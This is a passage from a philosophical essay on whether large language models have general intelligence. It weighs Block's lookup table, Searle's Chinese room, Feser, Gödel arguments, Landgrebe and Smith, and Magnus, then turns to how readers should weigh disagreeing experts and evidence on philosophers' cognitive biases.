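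The third batch of *First Proof*, released on 14 October 2026, includes such a test. *From Solvers to Research* explains that an incorrect solution can receive a negative score, while a blank page gets zero. Suppose a correct proof earned one point and an incorrect one lost one point. A system that submitted a proof for every problem and was right 40 per cent of the time would average −0.2 points per problem (0.4 − 0.6). It could score above zero only by recognising which of its proofs were bad and withholding them. This seems a fair demand, because one of the four systems in the second batch made so many errors in its proofs that *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which used the referees' reports to test automatic checkers, excluded it.

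So the Comment's reply answers the crude objection but hardly addresses the better one. Poor judgement of one's own reliability probably doesn't rule out general intelligence either, since plenty of intelligent people are overconfident. But it limits what we can infer from a system's successes, because we can't assume that the system will warn us when a task is beyond its abilities.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

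Philosophers have made predictions like these before. Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known ones in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He was criticising the AI of the time, which tried to produce intelligence from explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that people mostly don't think that way. An experienced driver slows down for a bend without consulting a rule. Anyone who tried to write down the driver's knowledge as rules would need further rules about when each one applied, and so on without end.

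He was largely right about that research programme, at a time when many of its leaders were very confident. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the rule-based programs as largely useless for dealing with real-world complexity, and the "expert systems" that followed worked only in extremely narrow fields.

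Dreyfus was less accurate when he generalised. He had mocked the chess programs of the early 1960s, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. He could fairly say that he had described the programs that existed when he wrote. But he also thought formal methods couldn't deal with translation or everyday language at all, and LLMs now handle both well.

Dreyfus's defenders can reply that LLMs learned from examples rather than from hand-written rules of grammar, so their success supports his view of skill. This reply has some merit, but Dreyfus also thought that a machine would need a body and human needs to know what is relevant in a situation. In the 1992 edition of his book, he extended this doubt to neural networks, which include LLMs. He expected that they would fail to generalise as we do unless they shared our bodies and needs. LLMs have neither, and their fluency is strong evidence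 against his prediction. Like Descartes, he had a good argument about one way of building a machine and applied it to machines built in other ways.

### Moving the goalposts

Many people who work on AI complain that sceptics keep changing the test. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, as Scientific American summarises him, has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, we downgrade it to something mechanical. People used to treat chess as a proxy for thinking, but it became much less important to the discussion after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

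The complaint is fair when a theory's supporters ignore a prediction it implied. Suppose a sceptic's theory implied a 5 per cent chance that LLMs would prove new theorems by 2026, and a rival theory implied a 50 per cent chance. Once LLMs prove new theorems, the odds shift towards the rival by a factor of 10. The sceptic can revise the theory to allow for the proofs, but the revised version gets no credit for fitting a result that was already known. If the same thing happens with the next two tests, we should expect it to happen with whatever test the sceptic names after that.

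Sceptics can fairly answer that a test may turn out to be a poor proxy. People thought that good chess required general intelligence because in humans it takes planning, memory and imagination. Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. This showed that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. The imitation game also turned out to be a poor proxy, since even a chatbot as simple as ELIZA fooled some of its judges.

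This answer needs evidence. Deep Blue and ELIZA did well on their tests but plainly lacked the wider ability. A sceptic who dismisses the *First Proof* results needs to show the same about the systems that produced them, and the fact that a machine could produce them doesn't show this. It also helps if the sceptic names the next test in advance. A commenter on Leiter Reports who works on computer vision still expects LLMs to be near their limits, but he sets a good example by admitting that they already do things he would once have assumed required human intelligence, and by trusting his own forecasts less as a result.

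Enthusiasts also change the criteria for AGI, usually to make them easier to meet. In a post reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro first objects that the Comment replaces robustness and reliability with success on benchmarks. That objection applies better to Jensen Huang. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he had already declared AGI achieved earlier in 2026, because an agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero per cent.

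## Objections that no test result can answer

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does, and argued that a computer running it would still not understand a word. He assumed this level of performance from the start, so he did not raise his standard as machines improved. If he is right, a sceptic can accept every test result, past or future, and still hold the objection. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions by different routes, and several have applied them to the claims of 2026. These philosophers don't all deny the same thing, and some of their arguments do depend on what machines can do.

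### The lookup table

The idea of the lookup table that Tim Maudlin used against the *Nature* Comment is much older than LLMs. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces it to 1956 and credits the philosopher Ned Block with the first thorough analysis, published in 1981.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A judge then types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Whatever the judge types, the list already contains a sensible reply. Block thinks this machine "has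 the intelligence of a toaster". His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that being intelligent simply means being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.
2. The lookup table could respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.
3. The lookup table isn't intelligent.
4. So being intelligent doesn't simply mean being able to respond sensibly. It also matters how a system produces its responses.

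Nobody could build this machine. A conversation of 500 words lasts only a few minutes, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one string, there would be just enough atoms for all the strings of 20 words, since 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰. Most strings are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

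Block himself estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's test, and replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. He is right, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Suppose a country's juries have never convicted an innocent person of murder. "Murderer" still wouldn't mean "person convicted of murder" there, because we can imagine a jury convicting an innocent person, who wouldn't be a murderer. On Daily Nous, Maudlin likewise calls the impossible size of the table "true but beside the point".

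But a conviction in that country would be excellent evidence of murder, even though being convicted isn't what makes someone a murderer. Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in the same way. The lookup table weakens that evidence only if the system might be one, and a system that can hold a long conversation on any subject can't be a lookup table. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated how long a test a lookup table could pass, given the age of the universe and the time signals take to travel. He also argues that a Turing test can show with overwhelming probability, though not prove logically, that a system has whatever else intelligence requires.

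Small lookup tables do exist. Programmers have worked out the best move for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that looks up these moves plays them perfectly without calculating during the game. So a judge should worry about stored answers when a test is short, narrow or public, and much less when people can ask anything.

McDermott rejects the premise that the table isn't intelligent. He argues that if a computer model of a human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table that gives the same answers. He would regard the table as an optimised version of the original program, and would grant it whatever mental states we had granted the program. The chess tables make this hard to accept, because they also came from a program that did an enormous amount of computation, all of it before the game began.

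Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One might point out, for example, that a machine using a table written last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block had already answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss it either.

Block's conclusion therefore seems sound, but it is weaker than many sceptics suppose. He doesn't require a machine to think as we do, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that imagined Martians are intelligent because their minds work quite differently from ours. He also thinks that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not merely its programmers'. His argument counts against an LLM only if the LLM works too much like the table. No LLM has room for the table,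 so it must hold a long conversation in some other way, which researchers can investigate.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. The people outside think of the sheets as questions and answers, and find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He argues:

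1. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow a program's rules by hand and give perfect answers in Chinese.
2. This person wouldn't understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that this person lacks.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument allows for machines that think. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Searle called our bodies and brains machines. Searle thought a machine would need causal powers like a brain's to think, and that no program could supply them on its own.

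The systems reply is that the man is only one part of the room. No single neuron understands English, yet a person made of neurons does, so perhaps the man, the rule book and the paper together understand Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

A defender of the systems reply can say that the memorised system isn't the same thing as the man who contains it. Suppose someone asks him in English whether he likes tea, and he says yes. Someone else asks in Chinese, and the rules produce the answer no, followed by a story about a childhood in Chengdu, none of which the man understands. It is at least as natural to say that his head now contains two speakers as to say that only the English answer means anything. Searle found this absurd, but what is true of the man needn't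 be true of everything that goes on inside him, so Searle needs an argument against it.

We should also be careful about trusting our intuitions about Searle's room. Suppose an LLM needs two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A man doing one operation a second without sleeping would take about 63,000 years per word. Most of us instead picture a man with a few sheets of paper, and our confidence that nothing in the room understands may come from that picture. The scale doesn't refute Searle, any more than the size of the lookup table refutes Block.

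According to the robot reply, a program could understand if it were connected to cameras and arms, so that tea normally caused its symbol for "tea". Searle says that the man would receive the camera's images as more symbols, and wouldn't know he was moving an arm. He adds that anyone who gives this reply has conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He is right, so the robot reply doesn't defend the claim that a program alone could understand. But his point about the camera again concerns what the *man* knows, so it works only if the systems reply fails.

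These replies undercut Searle's argument that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they don't show that it does. Block, who described a similar robot with a small Chinese speaker inside it, thought that some systems of this kind are intelligent, depending on whether the causal relations among their inner states mirror those among ours. The question of what makes a system's words mean something to the system itself remains open. Better answers from the machine can't settle it, because Searle already assumed that the answers were perfect.

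### Simulation and stage magic

The philosopher Edward Feser, who works in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, applied a similar argument to the Comment within days of its publication. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) first accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question, that is, assuming what they set out to prove. They define general intelligence by "cognitive" tasks without saying what makes a task cognitive. If cognitive tasks are those that require intelligence, the definition is circular. He also considers the definition too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence could meet it. A miner can't prove that he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since pyrite is yellow too.

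This criticism is partly fair. Someone who denies that a chess program has even narrow intelligence won't be persuaded by a definition that takes such programs as examples of it. But the miner can weigh and scratch the lump, and pyrite is lighter and harder than gold. Feser's other example, heavy water, looks like ordinary water but has a different composition, and an ice cube made of it sinks in a glass of ordinary water. In both examples, enough tests reveal the hidden difference, so they give little support to his claim that tests of behaviour can't do this for intelligence.

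His second complaint is that we already know AI isn't intelligent:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.
2. Nothing can do this without grasping meanings.
3. A computer responds only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings.
4. So a computer can only simulate intelligence, however well it performs.

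Feser compares AI to stage magic. We know that David Copperfield isn't performing real magic because we know that he uses sleight of hand and illusion. We don't need to infer this as the best explanation of the evidence. Feser thinks it would be silly to treat real magic as a competing hypothesis, and equally silly to treat the intelligence of AI as one.

If the premise about physical properties rules out meaning in a computer, it seems to rule it out in a brain too, since a neuron also responds to voltages and chemicals and not to what a sentence means. Chen and colleagues can say that meaning depends on how the physical parts are organised. In a passage that Feser quotes, they call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". This is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, so different materials can realise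 it. Feser objects that one could defend the intelligence of a stone by saying that it needn't resemble a human, but a stone does nothing that intelligence would help to explain.

Feser can accept the comparison with neurons because he believes that the human intellect isn't physical, a view he defends in his book *Immortal Souls*. His argument against AI therefore depends on this much larger claim about people. It gives readers who think that people are entirely physical no reason to treat computers differently, and they could accuse Feser of begging the question in turn.

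The comparison with magic also assumes that a simulation always falls short of the real thing. A magician who pretends to saw someone in half hasn't done so, but someone who imitates a singer by singing every note really is singing. Rapaport thinks cognition may be like singing, because a simulation of information processing can be the real thing. Feser would answer that a computer's output counts as reasoning only because we read it that way, so the dispute is again about meaning.

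An anonymous reader of Feser's post asked him whether there is anything computers will never do because it requires intelligence. Another reader answered for him that the question misses the point, because no amount of clever design would make a machine think. Feser writes in the post that AI programs can often be "tripped up" because they don't understand, but that more data or a better algorithm would only make the simulation more convincing. So a system that nobody could trip up wouldn't change his mind.

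Part of this disagreement is about what "intellect" means. In an essay in The Hinternet, a writer who has argued that AGI is impossible contrasts two uses of the word. For Aquinas, the distinctive work of the intellect was to abstract universal concepts from experience. For AI researchers, the writer says, "intellect" is nearly a synonym of "power", meaning the ability to bring things about. Feser means something close to Aquinas's intellect, whereas OpenAI's charter is plainly about power.

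### Two arguments from mathematics

In 1961 the British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that the mind isn't a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, one that amounts to "these rules can't prove this statement". Lucas and Penrose claim that humans can see it is true, so no such set of rules captures everything the human mind can do. The standard reply is that we can see only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the rules themselves can normally prove that much. To know that the statement is true, we would have to know that the rules are consistent. We have no way of knowing this for rules complicated enough to describe a human mathematician, and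 people contradict themselves often enough to make it doubtful. So nobody has shown that Gödel's theorem limits machines more than it limits us.

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from a different branch of mathematics. They argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible, and on 9 October 2026 they defended the claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. With one premise that Rapaport draws out of their book, the argument is this:

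1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. A machine could match human intelligence only by running an adequate model of the system that produces it.
5. So no machine will match human intelligence.

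Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one that keeps changing its parts, its boundaries and its behaviour, as the weather and the stock market do. Their central formal claim is that such systems aren't ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, but one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with £100, the typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about 52p after 100 rounds, while a few enormous winners raise the average to about £13,150.

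Machine learning assumes that the data a system will encounter come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human life, which keeps producing situations that no sample of the past represents. A low error rate in training therefore does not guarantee good performance later. People can respond suitably to such situations without preparation, and Landgrebe and Smith call this ability intelligence.

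The lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. Nobody can guarantee that a newly qualified doctor will cope with a new disease, yet many doctors do. Peters's gamble has an exact one-line model, so mathematics can still model a process that isn't ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are much harder than this example, so they need a separate reason to think that nobody could ever model such systems well enough. According to Rapaport, their book shows at most that no *known* mathematics would do. There is a proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof covers all possible programs, including those nobody has thought of, and Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing similar.

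One objection to Landgrebe and Smith's view is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of this principle in 1985, for a universal quantum computer. They give three answers. First, the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Second, to apply it to a brain, we would need the equations and exact starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for their surroundings, which we can't obtain. Third, even an exact simulation would only reproduce the history of one brain, without predicting the open world around it.

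The answer about starting states is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular person's brain particle by particle, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes this point with hurricanes. We may be unable to predict the minute a particular hurricane will reach land, but we can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do.

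In their final answer, they seem to concede the point the objection depends on. A living brain also has only one history, and it can't predict the open world either. If an exact simulation did as well as the person, it would have human-level intelligence by any criterion based on performance.

Simon also asks in what sense people cope with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets. If we cope by using rough and often mistaken models, computers can use rough models too. If rough models aren't good enough, we don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith deny demanding perfection from machines. They say we can't model even a foraging parrot's response to a new situation, at any level of exactness. But developers built software that translates well by training a network on examples, without modelling a translator's brain or understanding how people translate. So a machine can match at least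 some human abilities without running a model of the human system.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmarks are unreliable, in reply to the objection that rising scores show growing general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that isn't publicly available to limit this memorisation. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out, while similar models scored over 70 per cent on Verified, though Pro's tasks are also longer and harder.

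The memorised solutions are a good reason to think the old scores were too high. The flawed problems are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because some of their tests rejected working programs, which would have made the scores too *low*.

Landgrebe and Smith say that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, and that models are still improving, if more modestly, on tests that resist contamination. They also predict that if people keep renewing a test with unfamiliar material withheld from training, machines will fail on sequences that were absent from that training.

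This makes their position partly testable, despite its mathematical form. AI systems solved several of the *First Proof* problems, whose answers were unpublished. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that mathematics and puzzle games have strict rules, which a school playground doesn't. But a machine that looked after children in a playground as well as a good teacher for several years would then refute them. If someone builds a thing that was supposedly proved impossible, the proof must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

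### A grab bag of abilities

The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks that the trouble with the Comment lies in its question. Magnus (2026), in *Turing cycles*, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and says that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing. The term AGI makes this worse, in his view, because it suggests fictional robots such as C-3PO. His argument is roughly:

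1. "Does AI have human-level intelligence?" has a plain answer only if human-level intelligence is one thing.
2. It is a tangle of related abilities and not one thing.
3. So the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

The best reply to Magnus is that these abilities tend to go together in people, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a single number called *g*. This correlation doesn't refute Magnus, because people with healthy hearts also tend to have healthy lungs, and nobody infers that health is a single ingredient found in both organs. The correlation also comes from comparing people with one another, and may not hold for machines.

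The comparison with health suggests that Magnus's first premise is too strong. A doctor can truthfully say that a patient is healthy, even though health consists of many things. A plain answer is hard to give only in mixed cases, such as a patient with an excellent heart and failing kidneys. GPT-5, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, is a mixed case, and "yes in a sense, no in a sense" describes it well. A machine with every one of the abilities would get a yes in every sense. So Magnus has a good objection to a plain verdict on uneven systems, but his argument doesn't imply that no machine could earn one.

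Some people go further and deny that anyone has general intelligence. In a passage Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues' Comment calls this view "coherent and philosophically interesting" but sets it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They can do that, at least when they put their claim in Chen's conditional form, that LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. Someone who thinks that humans have none can accept this and conclude that LLMs have none either. Magnus's objection is harder to set aside. If human-level intelligence is a particular collection of abilities, a model with a different collection may be neither above nor below the human level.

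### What such a sceptic can grant

Suppose a machine one day does everything people expected of an AGI. It learns new jobs, runs a laboratory and argues cases in court, and it does all this well for years. Some of these sceptics could accept that the machine does these things and keep their view, while others would have to give it up.

| Argument | What the machine supposedly lacks | Can its defender accept that the machine does all this? |
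|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Nothing, unless it works too much like the table | Yes |
| Chinese room | Understanding | Yes |
| Feser's simulation argument | A grasp of meaning | Yes |
| Gödel argument | A kind of mathematical insight | Not if it matches human mathematicians in everything |
| Landgrebe and Smith's argument | The ability to cope with new situations | No |
| Magnus's grab bag | No single thing | Yes |

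Searle and Feser can consistently accept that the machine is an AGI by a performance-based criterion such as Mollick's or DeepMind's and deny that it has "real" intelligence, because they mean that it doesn't understand anything. A philosopher who thinks that real intelligence requires experiences, and that the machine has none, can do the same. They can all say that the criterion measures something other than intelligence in their sense, and a defender of the criterion can agree.

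But someone who takes this position can't also use the lack of real intelligence to predict that the machine will fail. People often say that LLMs will never replace lawyers because they don't really understand the law, but this follows only if a lawyer's work requires real understanding. Searle's own example makes such assumptions doubtful, because the man in the room converses perfectly without understanding anything. One commenter on Feser's post, who also disagrees with the Comment, notes that machines able to do every human job or to develop weapons that could wipe us out would have massive consequences whether they were intelligent or only simulating intelligence. A government preparing for such machines would learn little from a sceptic like Searle or Feser refusing to call them intelligent, since he would refuse whatever the machines could do.

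Those who accept AGI face a matching restriction. If Chen and colleagues defend their verdict on performance alone, they can't then treat it as proof that LLMs understand what they write, let alone that they feel anything. Whether LLMs understand or feel can matter a great deal, for example to someone who wonders whether an LLM can sincerely apologise or whether deleting it would wrong it.

The essay in The Hinternet gives an example of what a performance-based criterion leaves out. It describes a boy who has just won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers and is full of nervousness, excitement and joy. The writer thinks the boy's feat has at least as much to do with his hormones as with his neurons, because people perform intellectual tasks to get something they want. A calculator adds faster but doesn't want to win. Someone who thinks this wanting is the most important part of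 human thought can hold that view and still accept that the calculator got every sum right.

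## Whose acceptance counts, and what philosophers now say

Philosophers' training helps them discuss whether a thinking machine would have to want anything, but it is much less useful for finding out whether Astra can learn a new job. Nobody is an expert on every part of the question of whether Astra is an AGI, so how much weight a person's verdict deserves depends on which parts they know about.

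### Which experts for which question

Suppose a critic says that Astra isn't an AGI because it can't learn on the job. The critic assumes that general intelligence requires this kind of learning, which is a claim about a concept. Philosophers are practised at examining such claims, because they look for counterexamples and notice when an argument uses one word in two senses. People who design tests are best placed to determine whether Astra got better at an unfamiliar job over six months, because they know how to choose tasks, prevent leaks and find a fair comparison group. If Astra did get better, machine-learning researchers and cognitive scientists can investigate whether the model itself changed or Astra only kept a longer file of notes. If it only kept notes, philosophers can ask whether that counts as learning.

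*The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey of these disputes, similarly traces them to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. It holds that progress requires clarity about one's philosophical commitments and, in many cases, close attention to new evidence.

People often judge parts of the question they haven't studied. On Daily Nous, a commenter called Gord wrote that, as far as he knew, AIs don't recognise patterns. Matt Brown replied that pattern recognition is, in a sense, all that neural networks do. Technical experts can make the same mistake about the philosophical part of the question. A commenter on Leiter Reports with a doctorate from Edinburgh's AI department and 35 years of related work wondered what Chen and colleagues were smoking. His experience is a good reason to listen to him about how LLMs work, but it doesn't make him an authority on what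 intelligence requires.

Chen and colleagues have an advantage here because their group includes philosophers, a machine-learning theorist and a linguist. But a joint article doesn't show who checked which claim, so readers can't assume that all four are equally qualified to vouch for every claim in it.

### Choosing between two philosophers

Dividing up the question doesn't help when two people with similar training disagree about the same part. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher who worked on the theory of knowledge, asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions.

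He also distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether LLMs are intelligent, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and how leading researchers assess it. Someone who knows all the arguments but is largely wrong about the primary questions is an expert only in a weaker sense. In the philosophy of mind, there are no agreed answers to the primary questions, so a reader can at most establish that both philosophers are experts in the weaker sense.

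Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Eddy Keming Chen and Tim Maudlin, both philosophers best known for work on physics, disagree about whether good performance is enough to show intelligence. Their disagreement is a good test of Goldman's list.

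Only insiders can check some of the statements in an argument. But readers without technical training can assess much of the dispute between Chen and Maudlin, because they can consider whether a machine with stored answers would be intelligent. Where readers can't assess the arguments themselves, Goldman suggests looking at how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every argument and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Quick, polished replies are a much weaker sign, because a witness can be coached to give them.

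By this standard, Maudlin did somewhat better on Daily Nous. He answered the charge of anthropocentric bias and then took a follow-up question, while none of the Comment's four authors replied under their own names. But people ignore blog comments for many reasons, and Goldman's test works best when both sides take part in a full debate.

Credentials don't separate the two very well either. Both hold posts at major universities, which shows that they can argue, but not that they know much about LLMs. Maudlin also published a well-known argument in 1989 against explaining consciousness by computation alone. That makes him better qualified on this subject than the label "philosopher of physics" suggests, though it also gives him an old position to protect. Neither is selling an AI model, so their interests help distinguish them from Jensen Huang much more than from each other.

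A track record would help most if readers could check it. People who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. There may never be a comparable way to check the claim that LLMs are intelligent. Readers can check only the predictions that come with such a claim, and Maudlin makes none in his comments on Daily Nous.

### Counting heads

Goldman warns against breaking the tie by counting the experts on each side without finding out how they reached their opinions. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence for his view, however many of them there are.

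The likelihood rule shows how much this matters. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to call a system an AGI when it is one as when it isn't. If ten such experts independently call the system an AGI, the likelihood ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but if nine of them are only repeating the tenth, it is still 3.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that going by numbers is often a bad idea. But he denies the general principle behind Goldman's warning, that opinions which depend entirely on one another never add weight. Followers can add some if they choose carefully whom to follow. For example, suppose someone endorses an expert's verdict 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This adds some support, but much less than the agreement of an independent expert, which would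 multiply the ratio by 3.

In the blog discussions, for example, Maudlin's comment on Daily Nous also appears on Leiter Reports, labelled a copy in its opening line. Brian Leiter then cited Maudlin and a commenter named Cottrell as his reason for thinking that it makes no sense to call LLMs intelligent. Someone who counted three denials here would be counting Maudlin twice, and Leiter's opinion isn't independent of Maudlin's. Leiter's agreement still adds some support, because he could have found the argument unconvincing.

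Goldman's criteria therefore don't clearly favour either Chen or Maudlin. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and argues for giving up the attempt to judge which expert to trust. That seems right when the experts are this closely matched, but too strong in general, since the criteria do give good reasons to trust either philosopher over someone with a product to sell. When experts are closely matched, a reader may do better to take particular points from each than to choose between them. For instance, one can accept Maudlin's point that performance doesn't guarantee intelligence without accepting his verdict on LLMs.

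### Does philosophical training improve judgement?

Much of the debate about AGI depends on how people react to imaginary cases, such as a lookup table or an alien on the radio. Psychologists and philosophers have found that irrelevant details can change ordinary people's reactions to imaginary cases. The "expertise defence" holds that philosophers' training protects them from this. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defence requires philosophers' reactions to differ from other people's and to be less easily swayed by irrelevant details.

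The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by showing moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them by flipping a switch that diverts it towards one person or, in another version, by pushing someone into its path. The order of the dilemmas affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts.

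Philosophers might do better with more time, or on cases in which they specialise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both possibilities in a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

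The study added a problem about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other would have a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", but the outcomes were the same. A problem about a nuclear accident had the same structure, and the first two rows below combine both problems.

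| Group and judgement | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the risky programme | 79% ("die") | 32% ("saved") |
| Non-philosophers choosing it | 83% ("die") | 43% ("saved") |
| Ethics specialists rating the two trolley cases the same | 56% (switch case second) | 26% (switch case first) |
| All other philosophers rating them the same | 52% (switch case second) | 42% (switch case first) |

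Since each philosopher received one of the wordings at random, the 47-point gap suggests that at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently with the other wording. Neither the delay nor familiarity with the problems reduced these effects. Ethics specialists shifted more than other philosophers in the trolley cases, though that difference may be due to chance.

People's choices moved closer to an even split in the second problem they read, which counts against one possible defence of these philosophers' choices as sensible. David Mandel has suggested that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better in that version. If that explained the choices, people should have shown the same pattern in the second problem.

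The results on general principles are more encouraging. The 2012 study also covered the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Philosophers endorsed it at a rate of 62 or 46 per cent, depending on the order of the earlier cases. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect of order had disappeared. But philosophers' answers to a separate question about harming people face to face still depended on whether they had read about pushing a man or dropping him through a trapdoor.

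Other studies support the same conclusion as the case judgements. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, used a test of knowledge to identify experts on free will and found that even among them, extraverts and introverts tended to judge differently. Tobia and colleagues examined whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that philosophers were about as biased in this way as other people, but in a different direction.

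Philosophers do have some advantages. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which they did unusually well on simple sums with tempting wrong answers. An excerpt in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment closer to the AGI debate, because it concerns the assumptions that words invite. Philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing these assumptions when the context ruled them out. But they were just as prone to a related bias, letting a word's most prominent sense affect how they understood it even where that sense didn't fit. "Intelligent" could well trigger this bias, since many people associate it with a conscious person.

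None of these experiments was about machines, and participants in the 2015 study chose to answer fairly quickly. Even those who had to wait, and were told to take as long as they liked, typically spent about a minute and a half on the first trolley case. A philosopher writing an article can think about a case for weeks and hear objections from colleagues. So the experiments don't show that philosophers' published views about AGI are unreliable, but they do give readers a reason to trust philosophers more when they point out a bad inference than when they report their intuitions about a strange case.

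Readers can also check whether their own verdict on LLMs depends on which examples they read first. In a passage quoted on Leiter Reports, Chen and colleagues say they drew on cases "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". It may seem natural to add an LLM to that list, but just as natural to exclude one after reading about a pocket calculator, a lookup table and a chess program. Anyone whose verdict changes with the order of the examples has little reason to trust it.

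### What surveys have asked

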